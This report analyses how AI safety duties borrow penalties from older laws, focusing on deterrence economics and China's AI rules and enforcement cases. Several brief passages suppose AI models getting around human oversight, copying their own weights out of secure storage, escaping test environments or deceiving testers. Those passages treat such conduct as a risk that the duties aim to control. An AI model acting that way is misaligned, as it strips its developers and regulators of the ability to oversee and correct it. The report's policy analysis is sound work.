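# Borrowed enforcement of AI safety duties and its limits

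## What does it mean for an AI rule to borrow its penalties?

A government that wants AI companies to take safety precautions can write penalties for careless companies into an AI law. It can also rely on older laws written for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or prosecuting computer crime. Many governments do this, at least partly. How much the older laws help depends on what the company did wrong, as two failings by an imaginary developer show.

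Suppose the developer runs a popular chatbot, and an engineer leaves a database of users' conversations open to the internet. In a country with a privacy statute, the company usually had a legal duty to secure that data, and a public authority can investigate and impose a fine. Evidence is easy to find because the records are exposed and users can complain. The proceedings don't depend on the product being AI, and a hotel chain that left its guest list open would face the same ones.

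Suppose the same company trains a stronger model and releases it without testing whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody's data has leaked, no network has failed, and subscribers are getting the chatbot they paid for. A privacy regulator has no grounds to open a case, and the police probably have no crime to investigate. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, other laws may apply, but the test is meant to prevent that harm. Unless a law requires the test and punishes companies that skip it, the company may lose nothing by skipping it.

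Outsiders may not even learn that a company skipped a safety evaluation. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers customarily publish with a new model. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). That may well be true, but without a published report the public had little way to check.

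Borrowed enforcement means using the penalties of older, general laws to punish breaches of AI-specific rules or guidance. The alternative is for an AI law to set its own penalty for breaches of its duties. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), for instance, allows the state's attorney general to sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own published safety framework. A residual penalty is also written into an AI rule, but authorities may use it only for breaches that no other law punishes.

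### Three forms of borrowing

Governments differ in how firmly they tie the AI rule to the older penalty. Article 21 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) expressly directs authorities to punish violations under the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, along with "other such laws". Where those laws have no applicable provision, authorities can impose residual penalties. They can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction by a deadline, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The cross-reference does not create a fine by itself, because an official still has to find a provision in an older law that covers the conduct.

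Japan's parliament passed an AI statute without penalties in 2025. Companies must "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes as a non-binding duty of reasonable efforts, common in Japanese legislation. Officials can issue guidance and advice and may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Japan's privacy, consumer and criminal laws still apply. To fine a developer, an authority has to prove a breach of one of those laws under that law's own requirements.

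Singapore and Australia have no general AI statute. Their governments publish guidance on how companies ought to develop and use AI, but ignoring it does not in itself break any law. An authority can act only if the same conduct breaches an older statute. The guidance might still help the authority's case as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

In practice, an official in China can start from the AI rule and look for a penalty that fits, while officials in Japan, Singapore and Australia have to start from the older law and ask whether a developer's conduct happens to fall under it.

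There is a reasonable argument for borrowing, since older laws already have working regulators, courts and precedents, and a legislature that writes AI-specific duties early may write the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this difficulty as an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so fast that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society open to serious harm. The paper defends California's response, which lets developers design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check the results. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

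### Seven duties of frontier developers

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that these companies can follow to meet their obligations under its AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* for the European Commission assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have those obligations. The code and the American state laws together yield seven duties, though no single text contains all of them in full.

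- Testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out whether a model could, for example, give expert help with a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The aim is to keep a company from releasing a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless.
- Following a published safety framework means writing down how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publishing the document and then complying with it. Without this duty a company could make promises in public and drop them quietly once a competitor pulled ahead.
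- Reporting serious incidents means telling a public authority, within a fixed time, about events such as a death that followed from loss of control over a model. Authorities can then respond, and warn others before the same failure happens elsewhere.
- Securing model weights means protecting the learned numbers that make up a trained model against theft and leaks. Whoever holds a copy can run the model, and can try to strip out the safeguards that its developer built in.
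- Keeping models under control in testing and internal use means confining and monitoring a model while staff test it or put it to work inside the company, before or without public release. The danger is a model that gets around human oversight and does damage, possibly before anyone outside knows that it exists.
- Giving outside evaluators access means letting qualified people who do not depend on the company examine its models or its compliance, with enough time and information to reach their own conclusions. This guards against assessments by the company's own staff that are self-serving or simply mistaken.
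- Protecting staff who report dangers means not dismissing, suing or contractually silencing employees who disclose serious risks to the authorities or to responsible managers. Much of the evidence of danger exists only inside the company, and fear of retaliation would keep it there.

The texts agree more on the outline of these duties than on their detail. For incident reports, the State of California gives developers 15 days, while the bill text of the New York State Assembly (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final enactment, set 72 hours. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The European code's limits range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The texts also differ on which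 events are reportable. Under the three state texts, theft of model weights as such is reportable only when it results in death or bodily injury. The European Commission lists the removal of weights from secure storage, by a thief or by the model itself, among the serious security breaches that a developer should report within five days.

The European code is far more specific than California's law about protecting weights. It calls for a register of every device and location that holds the weights of an unreleased model, encryption of those weights in storage and transit, background checks on staff with access, and isolation of models so that they cannot copy themselves out. Its baseline outside attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. California instead requires a large developer to describe in its framework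 how it secures unreleased weights, and then to do what it described. California handles capability thresholds, internal use and outside assessment the same way, so the strength of four of its seven duties depends heavily on how much each developer chose to promise.

"Access for outsiders" also covers both testing models and auditing companies. The European code mostly concerns evaluators who test the model, and it suggests at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement a first, with no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor will check whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, and could find full compliance without learning what the model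 can do.

Many developers had promised parts of this list before any legislature acted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade, along with DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation and its grades are its reviewers' judgments, so a failing grade does not show that a company broke a promise, let alone a law. Still, xAI's case suggests that a published policy is weak evidence of good practice.

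### What the older laws protect

Governments borrow penalties from four families of law, each written with a different victim in mind. Personal data laws protect people against the improper collection, use and exposure of information about them. Cybersecurity laws protect networks, computer systems and the services that depend on them against intrusion and breakdown. Consumer laws protect people who buy or use products, chiefly against false claims and unfair terms and in some countries against unsafe goods. Criminal law protects the public against conduct grave enough for the state to prosecute, and guilt usually depends on what the accused knew or intended. The most important crime for AI developers is unauthorised access to computers. A frontier developer can violate any of the four kinds of law, since it holds users' data, operates large computer systems, sells subscriptions and runs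 software that can act on other people's machines. Whether one of these laws can punish the breach of a particular safety duty depends on five conditions: subject matter, trigger, reach, proof and sanction.

### A duty without a penalty, and no duty at all

Critics who call an AI safety rule toothless may mean that the developer has a legal duty but faces no usable penalty for breaching it, or that the developer has no legal duty at all.

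California's statute contains an example of each. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act itself. The act also requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties for evaluation, but it does not require them to give any third party access. A developer that never promised outside access does not appear to breach the act by refusing it.

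These situations need different fixes. A small developer that hides an incident has breached a duty, so a prosecutor can look for a penalty in an older law, and the legislature can add one to the AI statute. No penalty can apply to a developer that turns an evaluator away until someone creates a duty to admit evaluators. Guidance creates no duty either, so developers are free to ignore it unless an older law independently requires the same conduct. Japan's duty to "endeavor" is harder to classify because it requires only effort, and an official would struggle to say exactly when a company had failed to try.

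Even a duty with a penalty attached is practically unenforceable if no authority could both prove a breach and impose a penalty that outweighs what the developer gains from it. A company that gains two months on its rivals by skipping a test may treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business. A very large fine would deter the company only if someone could prove that it had skipped the test.

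## When can an older law punish the breach of an AI safety duty?

An older law can supply the missing penalty for an AI safety duty only if it meets all five conditions by itself. If a privacy statute allows very large fines and a cybersecurity statute contains a fitting duty but only a very small fine, an authority cannot impose the privacy statute's fine for a breach of the cybersecurity duty.

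### The five conditions

Subject matter means that the breach involves something the older law protects, which may have little to do with how dangerous the breach is. Suppose a developer stops monitoring a model that its engineers use to write code. A privacy regulator may have a case about how the company protected customer records if the model can read them. The regulator has no case if the model works only on the company's own software, because no personal data is involved, even though the lapse may be just as dangerous.

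Trigger means that the law applies to the breach itself, even if no harm has followed. The police can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road, but they cannot charge anyone with causing a death until somebody has died. Older laws that bear on AI include both types. If a developer lets staff copy model weights onto private laptops, an authority can act the same day under a law that requires security measures. A law that only compensates the victims of a theft cannot be used until a thief has taken the weights and hurt someone with them.

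Reach means that the law covers the developer and the model in question. A consumer authority can usually pursue a foreign company that sells subscriptions to local residents. If the company only uses the model inside its own offices abroad, there are no local consumers to protect. Even when the law applies, collecting the money can be a separate problem. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, would make liability central to AI governance but concedes that judgments against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce if it has few assets in the country where people were injured. An authority would have the same difficulty collecting a fine from that developer.

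Proof means that an authority can learn of the breach and establish it with evidence. A skipped test can easily stay hidden. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe a similar problem in cybersecurity. Organisations historically had to report breaches of personal data but not most other incidents, such as ransomware and espionage, and most organisations kept quiet about those for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Even a company whose network was attacked with AI-written malware may never find out that a model was involved, let alone which one.

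Sanction means that the penalty outweighs what the developer gains from the breach. A fine that would ruin a corner shop may be trivial to a company that spends billions on computing. The penalty has to be larger when the developer is less likely to be caught, so sanction and proof are hard to judge separately.

### No penalty without an earlier rule

Under the principle of legality, an authority may punish someone only if a law already in force made the conduct punishable and set the penalty. This limits how broadly an official can read an older law that does not quite fit the conduct.

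Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets strict limits on criminal punishment, and governments may not depart from them even in wartime. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), only the law can define a crime and prescribe a penalty, and courts must not extend criminal law to the disadvantage of an accused person, for instance by analogy. People must also be able to find the law and foresee how it applies. A government cannot necessarily avoid these rules by calling a heavy fine "administrative", because the court also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

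China, Japan, Singapore and Australia are not parties to the Convention, but China has a comparable rule for administrative penalties. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) allows authorities to punish only on the basis of published provisions in laws, administrative regulations or government rules. Other official documents, such as a technical standard for AI testing, cannot create a fine or any other penalty, however precisely they describe the test. Ministries can create some fines by departmental rule, but only up to a limit that the State Council sets.

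Suppose a statute requires network operators to guard against intrusions and data leaks. A developer with well-defended servers releases a model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. An official might call the model "insecure" and fine the company under the statute. But a company that read the statute beforehand would have found nothing about biology, so the official would be inventing a duty after the event and punishing the company for breaching it. The fine might seem welcome in this case, but an official with that freedom could just as easily use it against a company or critic that had done nothing wrong.

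Authorities can still apply old statutes to new technology. A ban on entering computers without permission covers someone who uses a language model to break in, even if it doesn't mention language models, because using a new tool doesn't change the duty. Broad terms such as "appropriate security measures" or "unfair practice" are harder to apply. Courts can clarify them case by case, and the European court treats case law as part of the law if people can find it and foresee its effect. Borrowed enforcement has its best prospects under these broadly worded laws, but developers will also contest it hardest there. An authority has a better case if it publishes its reading of a broad term in advance than if it first announces that reading in the penalty decision.

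### How large the penalty has to be

Discussions of deterrence usually start with *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968), which applied ordinary economic analysis to lawbreaking. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. Offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits. The model is surely too simple for many violent crimes, but it is a better fit for a company deciding whether to pay for a safety test.

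Say that a breach gains the company an amount G, and that with probability p an authority detects it and imposes a penalty that costs the company F. On average the breach is worth G − p × F. If the company cares only about averages, which economists call being risk neutral, the law deters it when

p × F ≥ G

A hypothetical Chinese developer has a yearly turnover of 20 billion yuan and skips a test, which saves it 30 million yuan in computing, specialists' fees and delay. The table applies three levels of fine found in Chinese law, and then a suspension of the developer's main service. It assumes that each day offline costs the developer 20 million yuan in income, net of saved running costs.

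| Penalty | Cost to the developer (F) | Chance of punishment needed to deter (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100,000 yuan | 0.1 million yuan | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| Fine of 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| Fine of 5% of turnover | 1 billion yuan | 3% |
| Service suspended for 30 days | 600 million yuan | 5% |

The smaller fines would not deter breaches even if the authority caught every one, because the developer would still be better off by 29.9 million yuan in one case and 20 million in the other. The turnover-based fine would deter them even if 97 in 100 went unpunished. Suspension would be almost as strong a deterrent, and its true cost may be higher than the table shows because some customers will move to a competitor and stay there.

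Suspension has two weaknesses, however. A model that the developer uses only internally has no public service to suspend. The threat also loses most of its deterrent effect if authorities suspend a service only when the provider refuses to correct the problem. A developer caught without a test could then run it late, at the same cost as running it on time. Its expected saving from skipping the test is (1 − p) × 30 million yuan, which is positive unless detection is certain. China's generative AI measures also allow suspension in serious cases, so deterrence depends heavily on whether officials would treat a skipped test as serious in itself.

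Other rules in China's penalty law affect the calculation. If one act breaches several provisions, the authority imposes only the heaviest fine, so it cannot add smaller fines together to reach a deterrent total. It must also confiscate illegal gains. If officials counted the 30 million yuan a company saved as an illegal gain, a company fined 10 million yuan would lose 40 million in total, enough to deter at a 75% chance of punishment. But the law defines illegal gains as gains obtained from a violation, which may not cover money a company never spent.

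Under the formula, a government could make up for poor detection by raising the fine. Becker pointed out that detecting and convicting offenders costs money, whereas a higher fine costs the state little. But this works only up to a point. With a 0.1% chance of punishment, the fine in the example would have to be 30 billion yuan, more than the developer's turnover. China's penalty law also requires punishment to be proportionate to the violation, and judges may hesitate to convict when the penalty seems excessive.

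Companies may also respond differently to the chance of a penalty than to its size. In Becker's model, a risk-averse offender reacts more to a rise in the penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of punishment, while an offender who enjoys risk reacts more to the chance. In studies Becker cited of seven serious crimes in the United States, the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. The crimes included robbery, burglary and car theft, so I would not assume the same of AI companies.

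The developer's gain from a breach is the hardest part to estimate. Skipping a test saves 30 million yuan, but being first to market may be worth far more. If a two-month lead brought the developer 2 billion yuan, a fine of 5% of turnover would not deter it, even if the fine were certain to be imposed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier developers are in this kind of race to be first. Their leaders describe advanced AI as decisive for humanity's future, and Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. This is an intuition, not a measurement, but it is a reason to treat any calculation based only on the cost of compliance as a lower bound on the gain.

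### Rules in advance or payment after harm

Many older laws fail the trigger condition because they only make a company pay for harm that has already happened. This would hardly matter if the prospect of paying made developers careful enough. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between such liability and safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

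Liability can fall short because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and may never be sued. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a company that has assets y, might cause harm h, and would be sued with probability q. Society loses h in an accident, but the company expects to lose only q × min(h, y). It therefore takes too little care whenever the harm exceeds its assets or a suit is less than certain. Shavell thought suits least likely where harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source, as with many health and environmental risks.

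Suppose the invented developer has assets of 20 billion yuan, its model could cause 100 billion yuan of harm, and victims would sue successfully half the time. The developer then expects to pay 10 billion yuan for a disaster, a tenth of the damage. A test that costs 30 million yuan and cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves society 100 million yuan on average, so it is worth running. But it saves the developer only 10 million yuan, less than the test costs, so the developer skips it.

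A rule that requires the test avoids this problem, because the authority can punish the omission without waiting for the disaster. The penalty can also be much smaller than the harm, so a company that could never pay 100 billion yuan in compensation can pay a fine of 1 billion. But Shavell's model assumes that companies obey the rule, so a testing requirement without a usable penalty has none of the advantage that regulation has in the model.

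The main argument for liability is that companies know more than regulators about the risks they create. In Shavell's model, a regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Companies with safer products then spend too much on precautions, and those with more dangerous products spend too little. Under liability, each company can fit its precautions to the risks it knows it creates. A frontier developer knows about its training data, its experiments and its staff's worries, which a regulator usually does not.

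In later work, Shavell adds an argument for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Under the more common negligence rule, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, so it has little reason to take precautions that a court could not check. Strict liability gives it a reason to take those precautions too. For example, a construction firm might replace an ageing crane because it would have to pay for any accident the crane caused. Similarly, an AI developer might spend an extra month investigating odd behaviour that no outside standard mentions.

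In negligence cases, courts may treat voluntary frameworks as evidence of reasonable practice, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The paper adds that a developer that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to a safety standard strengthens the case that the standard represents reasonable care. Skipping a test might therefore help make a developer liable for compensation even if no regulator could fine it, but only if someone is injured and can show that the omission was the cause.

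The knowledge argument is weaker for dangers that a developer has not yet investigated. A company that never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons may know no more about that risk than a regulator does. In Shavell's model, a rule can correct companies' mistake when they underestimate a risk and the regulator has better information. A government with intelligence about terrorist groups might well have such information.

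Whether a frontier developer could pay for a disaster depends on the company and the disaster. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it. Many start-ups plausibly could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which had little cash to spare but might have raised more from investors. These judgments used 2025 figures, and the start-ups' finances were changing quickly. Trout concluded that inability to pay was a smaller problem for the industry than competition.

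That conclusion holds for $20 billion but not for every possible catastrophe. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to guard against even greater harm. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, in smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers would then pay in advance for risks they could never cover afterwards. Weil acknowledges that this fails if no smaller accidents come before a catastrophe.

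In principle, insurers could get developers to take everyday precautions by charging careless ones more for liability coverage. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt this would work, because insurers tried something similar with cyberattacks and largely failed. They lacked data on incidents, relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and did not know which safeguards worked best. They often helped clients limit legal exposure without making attacks less likely, for example by bringing in lawyers early to shield information from later lawsuits. AI risks are at least as hard to measure, and insurers may never see enough AI catastrophes to price the risk of one.

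Academic and regulatory work on responsible AI has mostly concentrated on prevention, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), but governments can use both safety rules and liability. Shavell found that combining them is generally best when liability gives companies some reason to be careful but not enough. The rule can then set a minimum, and the more dangerous companies will exceed it because they have more to lose in court. Once companies expect to pay for only a small fraction of the harm they cause, liability no longer leads any of them to exceed the minimum, and only the rule makes them careful. Older liability laws may therefore add useful pressure when a developer could pay for an accident and victims could trace it, but they add very little when a catastrophe is beyond any company's means. In that case, a safety duty needs a penalty that applies before anyone is hurt.

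## How do China's AI rules obtain their penalties, and what has been punished?

China has far more binding AI rules than Japan, Singapore or Australia, but ministries wrote most of them, one subject at a time. The rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content and, since July 2026, AI companions. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, built on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The penalties depend heavily on those laws, because a Chinese ministry acting alone can create only small fines.

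### How Article 21 works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the generative AI measures with six other national bodies in July 2023. The measures are a departmental rule, so they rank below laws passed by the legislature and regulations issued by the State Council. Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in those higher-ranking texts. They use the article's own penalties only "where laws and administrative regulations are silent", in the English translation of the central government's text. Conduct that amounts to a crime goes to the criminal courts.

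A chatbot provider that keeps records of users' conversations without the right to do so breaks both Article 11 of the measures and the Personal Information Protection Law, so officials can use that law's fines. If a provider gives vague instructions to the people who tag its training data, it breaks Article 8, which requires clear tagging rules, but officials would struggle to find a matching offence in the older laws. The provider would probably face only the residual penalties, which start with a warning or a deadline for fixing the problem.

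The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have let officials fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and end its service if it refused to correct a violation or the case was serious. The final version contains neither power, as the law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所) shows in its comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). The accounting firm PwC (普华永道) explains the deletions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) as an attempt to balance regulation with technological development by guiding companies towards correction first.

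Dropping the fine did little to weaken deterrence of large developers, since the maximum was only about US$14,000. Removing officials' power to end a service probably mattered more, though they can still suspend one.

### The ceiling on ministry fines

The CAC could not have set a much higher fine by itself. The State Council, China's cabinet, limited the fines ministries can set in a notice on applying the administrative penalty law (国务院, 2021, 国发〔2021〕26号). A ministry may create a fine by departmental rule only where no law or State Council regulation exists yet and the need is urgent. The fine cannot exceed 100,000 yuan or the fines that laws and regulations set for similar violations. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that have harmful consequences and concern either people's lives and health or financial security. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval.

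Where a law or regulation already fines some conduct, a ministry can add detail but cannot go beyond the conduct, types of penalty and range of fines already specified. It cannot, for instance, apply the Cybersecurity Law's fine for a large data leak to a skipped AI safety test. Under the notice, ministry fines are a stopgap. If a fine needs to continue and deserves a firmer legal basis, the ministry should ask the State Council to propose a law or issue a regulation.

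In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies set fines up to the maximum they were allowed in their measures on human-like AI services, which cover companions, virtual partners and other products that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a scheme much like Article 21, with fines added. Officials first apply the penalties in other laws. If those laws specify none, officials can warn or denounce the provider and order corrections, which may include a halt to new registrations. A provider that refuses to make corrections, or whose case is serious, may have to stop offering the service and pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and harm follows.

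The measures prohibit content that encourages suicide. If a companion chatbot encouraged a user who then died by suicide, the largest fine under the measures would be about US$30,000. Prosecutors or the victim's family might have a case under other laws, but the measures themselves add very little financial pressure.

The Cybersecurity Law has allowed larger fines since its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Before then, an ordinary network operator that failed in its security duties faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. The maximum is now 2 million yuan if the failure has grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Operators of critical information infrastructure face fines of up to 10 million yuan for especially grave consequences, such as the loss of the infrastructure's major functions.

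Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a serious violation. The table compares these maximums with the 20 billion yuan annual turnover of the hypothetical developer in the previous section.

| Rule | Highest fine | When it applies | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | None of their own | – | – |
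| Human-like AI measures (2026) | 100,000 yuan | Provider refuses to correct, or serious case | 0.0005% |
| Human-like AI measures (2026) | 200,000 yuan | Danger to life or health, with harm | 0.001% |
| Cybersecurity Law, ordinary operators | 2 million yuan | Grave consequences | 0.01% |
| Cybersecurity Law, critical infrastructure | 10 million yuan | Especially grave consequences | 0.05% |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | Serious violation | 5% |

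Only the last of these fines could plausibly exceed what a frontier developer gains from breaking the rules, and it applies only to mishandling personal information.

The amendments also gave the Cybersecurity Law its first article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. Developers cannot breach the article because these are tasks for the state, set out in the law's chapter on support and promotion. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, likewise concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers. Article 20 might encourage ministries to write rules on risk assessment, but the State Council's ceiling would still limit any new fines in those rules.

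### Research, internal use and foreign models

The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it publicly there. The April 2023 draft mentioned research and development as well as use, though it too was aimed at products serving the public. PwC suggests lawmakers may have wanted to leave room for separate rules. It also points out that the exclusion is loosely worded, since the measures already didn't apply to a company with no public service.

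A frontier developer can therefore train a model, test it and give it to thousands of employees before the measures apply to it. Some of the most serious risks arise in that period, when the model might escape its test environment or a thief might copy its weights. The companion rules seem to have the same gap, since Latham & Watkins expects them not to cover services for internal use or research.

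Open release may be another way around the rules. In a *Science* article on China's approach, several leading Chinese legal scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek explained that the country regulates providers of AI services but exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to AI Safety in China. They also warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggested more caution with frontier systems. Most large developers also run a public chatbot or sell access through a programming interface, and the measures cover services provided through such interfaces. But a company that only published its weights might have no service for officials to suspend.

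These exclusions do not affect the older laws, which set their own scope. A developer whose model is for internal use only must still secure its network and its employees' personal data, but the generative AI measures do not require it to assess the model.

Article 20 of the generative AI measures relies on blocking to deal with services from abroad that break the rules. The CAC notifies other bodies, which take technical or other measures against the service. The amended Cybersecurity Law also makes overseas parties legally responsible for activities that endanger China's cybersecurity, and allows sanctions such as freezing assets if the consequences are serious. A foreign developer may lose its Chinese customers if its service is blocked, but blocking does not penalize a company that has none.

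### Ten published cases

On 15 September 2026 the CAC (国家网信办, 2026) described ten recent enforcement cases. Eight concerned cybersecurity, data security or personal information, and local offices imposed fines in six of those. Two concerned AI services, and neither led to a fine. The CAC did not publish the fine amounts. It chose the cases for publicity, so these proportions may not hold across all its enforcement.

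Several of the cybersecurity cases resemble failures that could expose model weights. A company in Anhui used a version of an open-source system that let outsiders in without authorisation, and left test data on it after development ended. Someone stole more than 2,400 audit reports, contracts, minutes and other internal files. The local office fined both the company and the manager directly responsible. These were business documents, so the case suggests that Chinese officials can punish the careless storage of valuable files, which would include model weights, even when the files contain no personal data.

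Officials in Henan warned and fined a hospital, and fined a manager, before they had found any theft. A weak password on the hospital's medical examination system gave access to patients' records. Officials ordered a full correction, but when they returned they found expired security tools and 700 remaining vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk. A Beijing software company paid a fine for failing to supervise a departing employee and notice the malicious code the employee had planted in its app. If officials applied the same approach to AI developers, a company could be fined for leaving its model weights exposed to outsiders or its own staff, even if nobody had stolen them.

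The Cybersecurity Law can also penalize companies for failing to report some incidents. A Shanghai electronics company ignored a weak administrator password from 2020 until attackers planted malicious code on its website in April 2026. The CAC faulted the company for poor security, a slow emergency response and failure to report the incident to the authorities. But that reporting duty concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it would not obviously cover an AI model that deceived its testers without damaging a network or leaking data.

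The Chongqing penalty in this group went to a property company that had installed more than ten cameras in its offices and collected over 5,000 pieces of facial data to identify customers and match them with sales agents. The local office warned and fined the company because it had not properly explained the purpose or obtained separate consent. The case had little to do with AI services. The other privacy fine went to a Shanghai company that collected excessive data about its users and sent it abroad without a required security assessment. Two other companies, one with insecure vehicle devices and one with an intrusive running app, received only warnings.

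The AI cases involved small intermediaries, as far as the descriptions show. A company in Sichuan ran a chatbot and image generator inside the messaging app WeChat. It had not added visible labels or the required hidden data to the output, and it had not met the safety assessment requirements. Officials ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models, also without the required assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem and deal strictly with the staff responsible.

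The penalties largely tracked the rank of the legal texts the CAC cited. In every case that led to a fine, it cited the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed by the legislature. In the two AI cases, it cited only rules issued by ministries. The Jiangsu company was caught breaching a clear legal duty, yet its punishment matched the mild residual sanctions in Article 21. These rules do not require testing whether a model would help with biological weapons, so skipping that test would not breach them.

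The Jiangsu company received a warning after offering AI services without an official security assessment, and the Shanghai company received a fine after sending personal data abroad without one. The Shanghai company had also collected too much data over several years, so the cases are not strictly comparable. But on this evidence, an assessment requirement has more force under the legislature's privacy law than under a ministry's AI rule.

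### Labelling and the ByteDance case

Breaching a law passed by the legislature does not always lead to a published fine either. In April 2026, the CAC acted against three services for failing to label AI-generated content properly. Reuters (2026) identified them as ByteDance's Jianying and Maoxiang apps and its Jimeng AI website. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) adds that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the generative AI and labelling rules.

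Local regulators summoned company representatives, ordered corrections, issued warnings and disciplined the staff responsible. The CAC gave no details of the individual penalties and announced no fine. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so this case is better evidence than the Jiangsu one of how officials treat a major developer. They publicly named its products and demanded changes, but chose not to impose a large fine to deter others.

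The duty to label is unusually precise. The labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 come with a mandatory national standard, which specifies details such as the size of visible marks and how to embed hidden ones. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), notes that Jimeng AI puts a visible watermark on free users' images but lets paying users download images without it. The rules permit this at a user's request if the provider keeps records and leaves the hidden label in place. Providers can therefore earn money by removing marks that regulators generally want people to see.

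Officials had used similar sanctions before the ByteDance case. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records action against unlabelled apps in November 2025. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in February 2026.

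The latest figures are far larger. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. It targeted fabricated news, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to children. The regulator's notice, 中央网信办 (2026), groups its examples under seven headings, six about social media accounts and only one about AI products. Providers of AI products could face warnings, fines, removal or closure if they refused to make corrections.

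### Prison for chatbot makers

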